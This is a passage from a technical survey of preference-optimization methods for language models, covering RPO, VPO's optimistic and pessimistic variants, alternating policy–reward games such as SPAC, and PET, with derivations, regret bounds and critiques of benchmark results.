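These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the exchange may still hold on some datasets when they fail. A very large network may also come close to representing the required averages. But without the conditions, the bound for the penalized objective doesn't automatically apply to RPO, and Huang and colleagues show that the max-min form can succeed on a problem where the min-max form fails.

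### How RPO performed

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested RPO on the two 7-billion-parameter models from the previous section. The beta series started from a fine-tuned Mistral model and used UltraFeedback. The gemma series started from a fine-tuned Gemma model and used a smaller dataset, a mixture of public preference data. DPO and RPO used the same settings apart from the SFT term.

In GPT-4 evaluations on 150 held-out prompts from each preference dataset, RPO's win rate against DPO was 56% in the beta series and 54% in the gemma series. The standard error with so few prompts is about 4 percentage points, so either result alone could be due to chance.

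The table shows the benchmark scores. MT-Bench has 160 questions, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figure is the length-corrected percentage of 805 instructions on which a version of GPT-4 prefers the model's response to its own. The remaining rows give the gemma series' accuracy on mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and programming (MBPP).

| Test | Reference | DPO | RPO |
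|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, beta | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| MT-Bench, gemma | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, beta | 7.2 | 21.2 | 23.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, gemma | 8.4 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| ARC Easy | 75.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 45.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| MBPP | 50.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| MBPP Plus | 44.2 | 43.9 | 46.3 |

RPO did better than DPO in seven of the nine rows, tied in one and was slightly behind in one. In three of the four chat rows, RPO's gain over DPO is small compared with DPO's gain over the reference model. On GSM8K, ARC Easy and MBPP Plus, RPO's gain is larger by comparison, because DPO barely changed the reference model's scores. For the mathematics, science and programming tests, Liu and colleagues used a variant that divides the SFT loss by response length and gives it a weight of 0.2. The training configuration lists a single random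 seed, so the run-to-run variation is unknown.

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use prompts from outside the training data. Liu and colleagues extend their guarantee to this case by multiplying the bound by the largest ratio of a prompt's probability in the new setting to its probability in training. They assume this ratio is moderate and support the assumption with plots in which the prompts' embeddings overlap, but the plots show only two of 1,536 dimensions and can't bound the ratio.

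### The same loss in other recipes

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) separately arrived at nearly the same loss in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. Their method is also called RPO, where the R stands for "reasoning", but they did not derive it from a max-min problem. A model generates 30 solutions to each mathematics problem, and each training pair contains one solution with the correct final answer and one with a wrong answer. The loss is the DPO loss plus an SFT term on the correct solution, with the SFT term divided by the solution's length.

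They trained Llama 2 Chat, with 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and compared the methods after one round.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| SFT on correct solutions only | 65.2% |
| DPO plus SFT term | 73.1% |

The combination beat both of its parts by a wide margin, so imitating good solutions doesn't by itself explain the gain. Running SFT before DPO didn't help either, which suggests that the term is needed during preference training. After four rounds, each with new solutions from the latest model, accuracy reached 81.6%. This is a stronger result for the loss than those of Liu and colleagues, but it comes from problems with checkable answers, not from human preferences.

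The term soon became common. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes DPO training with an SFT term on preferred responses, weighted at 0.2. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model for judging other models' answers, trained with the SFT term weighted at 1. Its developers applied the term only to preferred responses because they did not want to make poor ones more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the combination as a standard option and gives its settings in TRL, a widely used training library.

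### Pessimism or an anchor for the preferred response

The Llama 3 report says the SFT term preserves the desired formatting and stops the log-probability of preferred responses from falling. Neither reason is pessimism about rewards. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can improve while both become less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected response falls faster. Pal and colleagues designed a variant called DPO-Positive to fix this in 2024, before RPO appeared, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DPO-Positive has a similar component.

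Several groups observed the problem. In Pang and colleagues' runs, preferred solutions lost probability under plain DPO and gained it when the SFT term was added. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) reports that DPO on synthetic data also suppressed the distribution it was meant to favor.

*3D-Properties* (2024) traces the effect to the gradient. As the loser's probability approaches zero, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the winner's probability also approaches zero, so the loss no longer pushes the winner's probability back up. With an SFT term of weight γ, this derivative approaches −γ/π(y⁺|x) instead, and the winner's probability can continue to rise.

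*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) derives the whole loss from this concern. It minimizes the DPO loss subject to a limit on how unlikely the preferred responses may become, then replaces the limit with a penalty, the weighted SFT term. The derivation doesn't involve an uncertain reward. Since the same loss follows from two arguments, evidence that it works doesn't favor either one.

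The two accounts overlap because probabilities sum to one. If the winner and loser both become less likely, other responses become more likely, and the comparison data may contain little information about them. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the falling probability of winners as a symptom of overoptimization. But the fall isn't always harmful. *AIPO* (2024), which trains in repeated rounds, found that a modified DPO loss improved performance even though winners and losers both became less likely. The responses that gained probability must have been good enough in that case. The final AIPO method still includes an SFT term.

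The two accounts differ on which responses the SFT term should use. The max-min derivation allows any baseline that the comparisons cover, including samples from the reference policy if that policy generated the logged responses. The anchoring account requires the winners. Liu and colleagues used only winners, so their experiments can't distinguish between the two accounts. Repeating them with reference samples in the SFT term would test more directly whether pessimism is responsible.

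The accounts also differ on the weight. Under the max-min theory, η should shrink in proportion to 1/√N, which is about 0.004 for the 55,000 to 60,000 pairs that Pang and colleagues used in each round. They tuned the weight on the length-averaged term and chose 1, with β = 0.1. For a solution of 200 tokens, this corresponds to η = 0.05, about twelve times 1/√N. Constants in the theory could explain some of the difference, but there is no reason to expect that tuning the weight for accuracy would produce the value that pessimism requires.

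## Rewarding or penalizing optimal value: one sign for optimism and pessimism

After the exchange of maximum and minimum, RPO's derivation minimizes the likelihood loss plus α times the value of the best policy. If the learner subtracts that value instead of adding it, the same objective favors uncertain responses. Cen and colleagues built value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) on this observation. VPO fits a reward by solving

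min over r of ( ℓ(r) − sign · α · J*(r) ),

and then uses the best policy for that reward. As before, J*(r) is the value of the best policy for r. Offline, sign is −1, and among rewards that fit about equally well the learner picks one under which even the best policy gains little. Online, sign is +1, and the learner picks one that promises a lot.

### Reward-biased likelihood

Kumar and Becker introduced the optimistic version in 1982, long before RLHF, for controllers that must learn the transition probabilities of a Markov chain while running it. A controller that always acts on its maximum-likelihood estimate may never try a better action if the estimate makes that action look worse than it is. Kumar and Becker therefore biased the estimate towards models with a higher optimal value.

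Later work applied reward-biased maximum likelihood to bandits. In 2023, "Maximize to Explore" by Liu, Lu and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning with general function classes, combining estimation, planning and exploration in one objective. Cen and colleagues base the proof of their online theorem on that paper's proof and add the opposite sign for offline learning.

When online RLHF samples responses only from the current policy, it has the same problem as the controller. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that when β is small, online DPO with this kind of sampling may need exponentially many rounds to find a good response that the reference policy rarely gives. Suppose β = 0.1 and one response earns a reward 1 higher than all the others but has a reference probability of e^(−10), or about 0.00005. The best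 policy would give it half the time, but a learner that samples two responses per round from the reference policy would see it about once in 11,000 rounds. With β = 0.05 and a reference probability of e^(−20), the best policy would still give it half the time, but the learner would see it about once in 240 million rounds.

### From optimal value to a policy loss

Comparisons determine the reward only up to an additive constant, so under either sign the learner could lower the objective without limit by shifting the reward. Cen and colleagues prevent this by calibration, allowing only rewards that average zero over a baseline policy's responses. Chen and colleagues instead subtract the baseline's average reward from J*, which has the same effect.

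Calibration also removes the sum over all responses from J*. As in RPO's derivation, write the reward as r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z and average over baseline responses. The left side is now zero, and the average of β log Z is J*(r), so

J*(r) = −β · E_base[ log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ].

The learner can estimate this from baseline responses alone, without sampling from π_r. Every policy is the best policy for some calibrated reward, so the learner can now optimize the policy directly. Dropping the term that contains only π_ref leaves

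min over π of ( ℓ_DPO(π) + sign · αβ · E_base[log π(y|x)] ).

With sign −1, the extra term is an SFT loss, and the whole loss matches RPO's for the same baseline. With sign +1, the term lowers the probability of baseline responses. The term equals −sign · αβ · E[KL(π_base ‖ π)] plus a constant. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) explain in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that it therefore pushes the policy towards the baseline offline and away from it online. The derivation also works token by token, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

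Offline VPO solves this problem once. Online VPO solves it again after each new comparison between two responses from the current policy.

### What the penalty does to each response

The gradient of J* shows how the extra term treats a single response. After calibration J*(r) is the average of β log Z minus the baseline's average reward. The derivative of β log Z with respect to r(x,y) is π_r(y|x), so for a prompt with probability ρ(x),

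∂J*/∂r(x,y) = ρ(x) · ( π_r(y|x) − π_base(y|x) ).

Suppose there is one prompt and each response has its own freely adjustable reward, which is the tabular case. The derivative of ℓ with respect to r(y) is the number of comparisons y should win according to r, minus the number it did win. With sign −1, the total derivative is zero at the solution, which gives

π_r(y) = π_base(y) + ( wins of y − expected wins of y under r ) / α.

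A response that no annotator compared has no wins and no expected wins, so the pessimistic policy gives it the same probability as the baseline does. Training therefore leaves the response's probability unchanged if the baseline is the reference policy, but reduces it to zero if the baseline consists of the preferred responses.

The formula also limits how much a few comparisons can change a response's probability. If a response has n comparisons, its probability can differ from its baseline by at most n/α. In the earlier example where response 3 wins its only comparison by luck, that win can raise its probability by at most 1/α.

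Now take three responses a, b and c, with a uniform reference policy, the same uniform policy as baseline, and β = 1. Annotators compare a with b ten times, a wins eight, and nobody compares c with anything. DPO wants π(a) to be four times π(b) but doesn't determine π(c). Pessimistic VPO sets π(c) = 1/3, so a and b share 2/3. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the fitted probability that a beats b is π(a)/(π(a) + π(b)) = 1.5·π(a). For α = 10, the formula becomes

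π(a) = 1/3 + (8 − 15·π(a))/10.

The solution is π(a) = 0.453 and π(b) = 0.213. Under the fitted reward, a beats b with probability 68%, compared with the observed 80%. As α approaches zero, this probability approaches 80% and the policy approaches (0.533, 0.133, 0.333). Even a very small penalty therefore determines the probability of c, which the likelihood alone does not.

A language model doesn't follow this rule exactly, because its responses share parameters.

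### Why the flip is not symmetric

The two signs differ in how hard the learner's problem is and in what its solution means.

For a fixed policy, J is linear in r, so J*, the maximum over all policies, is convex in r. With sign −1, the objective ℓ + αJ* is a sum of two convex functions. If the reward class is also convex, every local minimum is global.

The pessimistic solution still needs the minimax exchange before one can call it a max-min policy. Cen and colleagues justify the exchange with a saddle-point lemma. Let r̂ be the solution and π̂ its best policy. Then for every other calibrated reward r and policy π,

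ℓ(r̂) + αJ(r̂,π) ≤ ℓ(r̂) + αJ(r̂,π̂) ≤ ℓ(r) + αJ(r,π̂).

The left inequality holds because π̂ is the best policy for r̂. For the right one, moving away from r̂ in any permitted direction can't lower ℓ + αJ*, to first order. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of a maximum equals the slope of the function that attains it, here J(r,π̂) with π̂ held fixed. So ℓ(r) + αJ(r,π̂) doesn't fall to first order in any permitted direction from r̂ either, and since it is convex, r̂ minimizes it. Together, the two inequalities imply that π̂ maximizes the penalized worst case. The proof needs a convex reward class, so it has much the same limits as RPO's exchange.

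With sign +1, the learner minimizes ℓ(r) − α · max over π of J(r,π), which is the same as minimizing ℓ(r) − αJ(r,π) over r and π together. Because the two minimizations can be done in either order, the resulting policy has the highest best-case value, after the penalty for poor fit, for any reward class. But the objective is now the difference of two convex functions, so it can have several local minima.

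It can also fall without limit. In the example with a, b and c, the learner can divide π(a) and π(b) by the same number and give the remaining probability to c. As that number grows, the DPO loss stays the same and the average of log π over the baseline goes to minus infinity. Shrinking π(c) towards zero also lowers the loss without limit. The optimistic problem has a solution only if the rewards are bounded.

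With rewards between 0 and 5 and α = 10, the same ten comparisons give these policies:

| Sign and baseline | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, uniform baseline | 0.453 | 0.213 | 0.333 |
| Optimistic, uniform baseline, global minimum | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.987 |
| Optimistic, uniform baseline, other local minimum | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic, baseline always gives b | 0.498 | 0.003 | 0.498 |

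With the uniform baseline, the policy at the global minimum explores c, as intended. But gradient descent on the three rewards, starting from the reference policy, ends at the other local minimum, where the policy almost never tries c. The first step raises the reward of a and lowers that of b by the same amount, pushing c's probability slightly below 1/3. The optimistic term raises the reward of responses that the policy gives more often than the baseline does and lowers the reward of the rest, so from then on it lowers the reward of c. The best policy's gain over the baseline grows if c is very good, but also if c is very bad, because a third of the baseline's responses are c.

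A baseline that never gives c avoids this trap. The gradient of J* for c is then π(c), which is always positive, so the optimistic term keeps raising the reward of c. In the last row, gradient descent from the reference policy reaches the global minimum.

Nan and colleagues show that online learning doesn't always need the optimistic sign. They study preferences that no single reward can describe, and look for a policy that no other policy beats. Their method adds a pessimistic SFT-type term to keep the updates stable, and explores with a separate policy trained to find opponents about which the data contain little information. The sign of that term and the search for new responses are therefore separate design choices.

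### The online regret bound

For online VPO, Cen and colleagues bound the regret, which is the total over T rounds of J*(r*) − J(r*,π_t), where π_t is the policy in round t. They assume linear rewards with d known features. Feature vectors have length at most 1 and all weight vectors have length at most B, so rewards lie between −B and B. Let ω be the largest ratio between a response's probability under the baseline and under the reference policy. With a suitable α, and with high probability, the regret is at most of order

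exp(2B + B/β) · √(ω·d·T),

up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks as 1/√T, the same rate as for upper-confidence-bound methods in bandits with numerical rewards. If the learner collects M comparisons per round instead of one, the bound falls by a factor of √M.

The proof splits each round's regret into two parts:

[ J*(r*) − J*(r_t) ] + [ J(r_t,π_t) − J(r*,π_t) ].

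The first bracket measures how far the learner's reward r_t underestimates the best achievable value. Because r_t minimizes ℓ − αJ*, this bracket is at most (ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r_t))/α. By the same likelihood argument as for the penalized objective, this bound is at most an allowance for chance minus a multiple of r_t's squared errors on past comparisons. The second bracket measures how far r_t overestimates the current policy's value. With d features, a policy can differ sharply from all earlier ones in only about d·log T rounds. In the other rounds, the errors on past comparisons limit the new error, and the negative term from the first bracket cancels most of that new error.

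Both exponentials come from converting one kind of error into another. The factor exp(2B) plays the same role as κ in FREEHAND's bound. The factor exp(B/β) appears because annotators compare two responses from the current policy, while a calibrated reward measures the policy's responses against the baseline's. The current policy may be up to exp(2B/β) times less likely than the reference policy to give a baseline response, and the bound contains the square root of that ratio.

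For B = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 163,000. Regret is at most 4B per round, so even with ω = d = 1, the bound doesn't improve on this trivial limit until about 1.7 billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The prescribed α is correspondingly small, about 0.0005 for 60,000 rounds, which makes the objective almost plain maximum likelihood. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum in every round, although the objective isn't convex.

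*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) writes VPO and two methods published at about the same time, XPO and SELM, as versions of one objective with the bonus αJ*. It aims to remove the exponential dependence on the size of the rewards. As *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, the 2025 paper measures regret in preferences instead of rewards and changes the exploration bonus to match.

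Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, trace part of the problem to how the learner samples responses. They prove lower bounds showing that existing optimistic methods can explore inefficiently. As Chen and colleagues explain, a fixed baseline determines which reward differences the optimistic term emphasizes, and these may not be the ones that matter for improving the current policy. Li and Yan use the current policy as the baseline and compare one of its responses with one from the previous policy. For a bandit with a single prompt, their regret bound grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) and depends only polynomially on the other quantities. The exponent is 0.52 for β = 0.1 and 0.67 for β = 1, so the bound grows faster with T than VPO's but avoids its enormous constant. It remains open whether this rate is the best possible and whether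 the result extends to many prompts.

### Experiments with both signs

Cen and colleagues first tested VPO on two synthetic problems, averaging over 50 runs. One was a bandit with ten responses and true rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the other had two-dimensional prompts, 50 responses and a linear reward with ten features. The reference policy also served as the baseline, and annotators labeled five pairs per round. With a well-chosen α, optimistic VPO had slightly higher regret than maximum likelihood in the first 100 rounds but lower regret in the long run. Pessimistic VPO did better than maximum likelihood at every dataset size. The bandit was an easy case for exploration because β was 1 and rewards were between 0 and 1, so the best policy changes the relative odds of two responses by at most a factor of 2.7.

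The offline experiments with language models used ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark with 1,172 test questions. Each training question gave three comparisons, between the correct answer and each wrong one. Llama 2 Chat, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the smaller Flan-T5-XL trained for 3,000 steps, with accuracy tested every 500 steps. Each method was tuned on validation data. VPO beat DPO and IPO on all three models. DPO's accuracy dropped markedly after 1,000 steps, while VPO's stayed stable.

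This result is weak evidence for pessimism. The baseline was the correct answers, so VPO was DPO plus ordinary supervised training on the correct letter, and the experiment did not compare it with supervised training alone. Pessimism also had little room to help, because every wrong option appeared in a comparison with the correct one.

The online experiments used the rejected responses as the baseline. In the tabular example this choice makes optimism favor untried responses, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the baseline must be fixed independently of the algorithm. The DPO loss also already lowers the probability of rejected responses, and the optimistic term lowers it further, so a gain could come from penalizing bad responses more strongly instead of exploring better.

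In one experiment, a small PaLM 2 model was trained to summarize Reddit posts from TL;DR, with a larger PaLM 2 model labeling the training data. The weight α started at 0.01 or 0.1 and shrank as one over the square root of the number of steps. VPO's win rate against the initial model fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher after 5,000 steps. When compared directly with online DPO, VPO did better with the larger α. The late gain fits exploration, which has to collect new data before it can help. However, the larger model also judged the results, so the test doesn't show whether people or another judge would prefer VPO's summaries.

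The last experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and used about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts, split into four parts. Cen and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on the first part, then three iterations of VPO on the others. PairRM, a model trained to compare responses, ranked the new responses. They took the DPO figures from the 2024 SELM paper by Zhang, Yu and colleagues.

| Iteration | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled: DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled: VPO | MT-Bench: DPO | MT-Bench: VPO |
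|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53 | 22.53 | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.12 | 21.84 | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.19 | 22.15 | 7.46 | 7.61 |

On AlpacaEval, VPO led after the first iteration, and DPO was slightly ahead after the next two. VPO's best score was 0.34 points above DPO's best. With 805 instructions, a plain win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so this gap could easily be due to chance. VPO also had an advantage because Cen and colleagues tried two ways of ranking new responses and reported the better result. On MT-Bench, VPO was ahead in the last two iterations, by 0.07 and 0.15 on a ten-point scale.

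VPO's lead on AlpacaEval came too early for exploration to explain it. The new responses for VPO's first iteration came from the initial DPO model, before the optimistic term could affect sampling. The higher score must have another cause, such as the extra push against rejected responses, the choice of ranking procedure or differences between the two papers' training runs. The lead had disappeared by the second and third iterations, when VPO was learning from responses from its own policies.

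## Solving the policy–reward game by alternating updates

RPO and offline VPO avoid the search for a worst reward by exchanging the maximum and the minimum, and that exchange can fail for neural reward classes. Other methods keep the original order and treat the penalized objective

F(π,r) = V(π,r) + ℓ(r)/α

as a game. A policy player maximizes F, a reward player minimizes it, and training alternates between them. As before, V is the policy's value relative to the baseline. These methods leave the KL penalty out of the game, so β = 0 below.

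### Which player moves first

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a move and the other (the follower) responds. In the max-min problem, the policy player leads and the reward player responds with the reward least favourable to that policy. If the reward player leads instead, the game becomes the min-max problem that RPO is based on.

The order of moves matters, as the earlier example with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) showed. A policy that moves first keeps the baseline's even split, while one that moves second picks a single response and does badly if the other reward is true.

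When both players are neural networks, their relative learning speeds determine which one leads. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that training an adversary to convergence before each update of the main player gives a Stackelberg game, while updating both at the same rate gives a simultaneous game, which can have a different solution. The reward player therefore has to learn much faster than the policy for training to approximate the max-min policy.

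Cheng and colleagues designed their offline method this way, with a critic as the follower. In the theoretical version, the method solves the critic's problem exactly in every round before the policy takes a small step. In the practical version, both players take one gradient step per mini-batch, but the critic's learning rate of 0.0005 is 1,000 times the policy's. The policy first imitates the logged actions for 100 epochs and then trains against the critic for 900, with 2,000 updates per epoch. After each step, the method projects the critic's weights back into a bounded region, which worked more reliably than weight decay. It also keeps the policy's entropy above a minimum.

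### Gradient descent–ascent

The simplest alternative is to give both players the same learning rate. The standard example of how this can fail is f(x,y) = xy, where the maximizing player controls x, the minimizing player controls y, and the solution is (0, 0). V has the same structure because it is linear in the policy's probabilities and in the rewards.

With step size s, simultaneous updates change x to x + s·y and y to y − s·x. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + s², so the players spiral outward. If they take turns, so that y responds to the new x, they circle the solution without converging to it. The table shows the distance after 1,000 steps with s = 0.1, starting from a distance of 1.

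| Update | Distance from the solution |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 145 |
| Alternating | about 1 |
| Simultaneous, with a penalty of 0.05x² on one player and 0.05y² on the other | 0.007 |
| Optimistic | 0.006 |

The optimistic update replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which damps the rotation. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) combines this update with KL and entropy penalties to train a generator against a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps. In the policy–reward game, a KL penalty would damp the policy's movement, and the curvature of ℓ damps the reward's movement in directions that the comparisons cover.

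Averaging also helps if the steps are small. With s = 1/√1000, the players still end up 1.65 from the solution after 1,000 steps, but their average position is within 0.09 of it.

Cycles also appear in real training. When Cheng and colleagues trained the policy against the lower of two critics' estimates, the policy's loss oscillated in a limit cycle between the critics when the penalty weight was small. They therefore trained the policy against only one critic.

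None of these remedies guarantees a solution when the policy and reward are neural networks, because F is then neither concave in the policy's parameters nor convex in the reward's parameters. Theory for such games guarantees at most a stationary point, where the gradients are zero, and simultaneous updates may cycle without reaching one. As the cube example showed, a stationary reward need not be the worst one, so evaluating the policy under it may overstate the policy's worst-case value.

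### Why the average policy solves the max-min problem

If the reward player can find the exact minimum in every round, a short argument shows that the average of the policies is nearly optimal, even for a nonconvex reward class. In round t, let r_t be the reward that minimizes F(π_t,r). The policy player then takes a mirror-ascent step,

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp(r_t(x,y)/τ),

where a larger τ means a smaller step. After T rounds, the learner returns the mixture π̄, which picks one of π₁, …, π_T at random and uses it for the whole response.

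The policy player's regret against a fixed policy π is how much more reward π would have earned in total over the T rounds. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over responses from π gives

KL(π ‖ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) = E_π[r_t]/τ − log E_{π_t}[exp(r_t/τ)].

By Hoeffding's lemma, the last logarithm is at most E_{π_t}[r_t]/τ + r_max²/(8τ²) for rewards between 0 and r_max. Summing over the rounds cancels all but the first and last KL terms, which leaves

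Σ_t ( E_π[r_t] − E_{π_t}[r_t] ) ≤ τ · KL(π ‖ π₁) + T·r_max²/(8τ).

With the best choice of τ, the average regret per round is at most ε_T = r_max · √(KL(π ‖ π₁)/(2T)). It goes to zero as T grows, which is what "no regret" means, and it doesn't depend on the number of possible responses. The guarantee for the mixture follows:

min over r of F(π̄,r) ≥ (1/T) Σ_t F(π_t,r_t) ≥ (1/T) Σ_t F(π,r_t) − ε_T ≥ min over r of F(π,r) − ε_T.

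The first inequality holds because the adversary must choose one reward against the whole mixture, whereas r_t is the worst reward for π_t alone. The second is the regret bound, and the third holds because an average can't be lower than the minimum. So the mixture's penalized worst case is at most ε_T lower than any other policy's, and the earlier bound for the penalized objective holds with ε_T added.

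Alternating updates do not require a convex reward class, unlike the exchange of max and min behind RPO. The hard step is the reward player's search for a minimizing reward, which can be NP-hard. If the search only finds an approximate minimum in each round, the guarantee weakens by the average gap across rounds.

### SPAC: playing both moves with one loss

Ji and colleagues apply this loop to language models in a method called self-play with adversarial critic (SPAC). Their theorem assumes that the reward class contains r*, that rewards never exceed R in size, and that the reference policy generated the compared responses. With high probability, the mixture's loss relative to the best policy is at most of order

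C′·κ·√(log(|Π|/δ)/N) + R·√(log(|Π|/δ)/N) + R·√(KL(π* ‖ π₁)/T),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. C′ is a coverage coefficient for the best policy π*. It is at least as large as C because its numerator uses the root-mean-square error instead of the average error. As with other penalized methods, the prescribed weight depends on the unknown coverage.

The term log |Π| can depend on the number of rounds, T. Each policy depends on the rewards chosen in all earlier rounds, so with M possible rewards the learner could reach as many as M^T policies, and log |Π| could grow in proportion to T. Cheng and colleagues point out that, for this reason, an unrestricted policy class in their setting forces a trade-off between regret and statistical error. The argument above avoids the problem by assuming that the learner knows each policy's average reward exactly.

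To remove the separate reward model, Ji and colleagues solve the mirror-ascent step for the reward:

r_t(x,y) = τ log(π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) + τ log Z_t(x).

Both V and ℓ involve only differences between rewards at the same prompt, so Z_t cancels, as in DPO. The reward player's minimization then becomes a minimization over the next policy:

min over π of (ατ/N) · Σ_j ( log[π(y_j|x_j)/π_t(y_j|x_j)] − log[π(y′_j|x_j)/π_t(y′_j|x_j)] ) + ℓ_DPO(π).

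Here y_j is a new response from π_t and y′_j is a baseline response. The DPO loss uses π_t as its reference policy and τ in place of β. Solving this problem finds the worst reward and updates the policy at the same time.

The first term lowers the probability of the model's own responses and raises that of baseline responses. As α approaches zero, one round of SPAC reduces to DPO. As α grows, SPAC approaches self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which trains a model to prefer given demonstrations to its own responses.

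The two versions are equivalent only if the policy class is rich enough. The learner can represent only rewards of the form τ log(π/π_t), so the set of representable rewards changes with π_t in every round. For this set to always include r*, the policy class must contain π_t reweighted by exp(r*/τ) for each t.

The proof also treats the winners, which the practical algorithm uses as its baseline, as ordinary samples from the reference policy. Using the winners' own distribution as the baseline throughout would fix this step, but would require changing the coverage coefficient to match.

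### Results on a 7-billion-parameter model

The loss above can decrease without bound, because the learner can drive the probability of a sampled response towards zero. The theorem rules this out by bounding the rewards. In the experiments, Ji and colleagues instead put the first term inside a log-sigmoid, so its influence fades as the baseline response overtakes the model's own.

This let the experiment use a weight of 1 on the average likelihood loss, whereas the theorem requires a weight that grows as √N, or about 141 for 20,000 comparisons if constants are ignored. The smoothed term's slope falls to 1/141 only when the implicit reward gap reaches about 4.9. At smaller gaps, the experiment is more pessimistic than this scaling suggests. The theorem also doesn't cover the smoothed loss.

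The experiment started from a fine-tuned Mistral model and used 60,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, split into three parts, one for each round. In each round, the current model generated one response per prompt and then trained for two epochs. The table shows accuracy on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks that includes TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

| Model | Average of six | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
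|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.10 | 43.03 | 39.65 |
| DPO | 61.95 | 49.52 | 36.01 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 62.68 | 57.66 | 38.97 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 60.57 | 53.97 | 34.87 |
| SPAC, round 1 | 63.05 | 54.43 | 38.67 |
| SPAC, round 2 | 64.35 | 55.54 | 41.55 |
| SPAC, round 3 | 64.47 | 55.78 | 40.86 |

SPAC kept improving on average, while SPIN declined after its first round. About half of SPAC's total gain came from TruthfulQA. All runs used one random seed. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism, because DPO never trained on the model's own responses. The benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, not the reward in the theorem.

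### The mixture, the last policy or the best one

The scores in the table are for single policies, but the theorem is about the mixture. Accuracy is an average over questions, so drawing one model at random for each question would give the mean of the models' scores. That mean is 63.0 for the starting model and the three SPAC models, 1.5 points below the last model's score.

The last policy can also be much worse than the mixture. In the two-reward example with τ = 1/4, if the first policy gives response 1 with probability 0.88, the worst reward is (0, 1), and the update lowers that probability to 0.12. The worst reward is then (1, 0), and the next update raises the probability back to 0.88. Each policy loses 0.38 relative to the baseline under its worst reward, but the mixture loses nothing under either reward. Choosing the best policy of the run doesn't help, because both are equally bad.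 Smaller steps would shrink the cycle.

Unrolling the updates shows what the last policy is:

π_{T+1}(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · exp( Σ_t r_t(x,y)/τ ).

After T rounds, the policy maximizes the average of the adversary's rewards minus a KL penalty with weight τ/T. Training for more rounds with τ fixed lowers this weight, so the policy responds to smaller differences in the average reward.

Cheng and colleagues note that their method has no guarantee for the last policy, and they report scores for both the last policy and the best of nine checkpoints. Across 24 robot-control datasets, the two scores differ by a median of about 1.6 points, but on five datasets they differ by at least 14. On one version of the pen-twirling task, the last policy scored 44 and the best checkpoint scored 74. An offline learner can't identify the best checkpoint, because that requires running the policies and observing their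 true rewards.

The mixture is simple to deploy in principle. Ren and Xie, whose method uses the same kind of loop, draw one policy at the start of each episode and keep it until the end. A language model would have to use one randomly drawn policy for each whole response, since switching policies between tokens gives a different distribution.

Drawing a model this way takes no more computation per response than a single model, but the developer has to store every model and keep it ready to serve. At 16 bits per parameter, each 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes. With rewards between 0 and 5 and a target at a KL divergence of 10, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 would take 12,500 rounds, and storing the model from each round would take 175 terabytes. The developer could instead train one model on responses from the mixture, but any difference between that model and the mixture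 would add to the error.

### PET: making the reward pessimistic first

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, look for a pessimistic reward that a developer can then optimize without a KL penalty. Their method, PET, restricts the policy player to best-of-n sampling from a base policy. Among best-of-n policies, the best for a reward r is the one that uses r itself to choose the response, so the min-max problem becomes

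min over r of ( E[max over i ≤ n of r(x,y_i)] − E_ref[r(x,y′)] + ℓ(r)/α ).

PET starts from an ordinary reward model. Each update lowers the reward of the response selected by best-of-n sampling, raises that of a reference response, and reduces the likelihood loss. The gradient doesn't need to include the selection's dependence on r, by the same argument as in VPO's saddle-point lemma. The policy player needs no training, which removes one source of instability.

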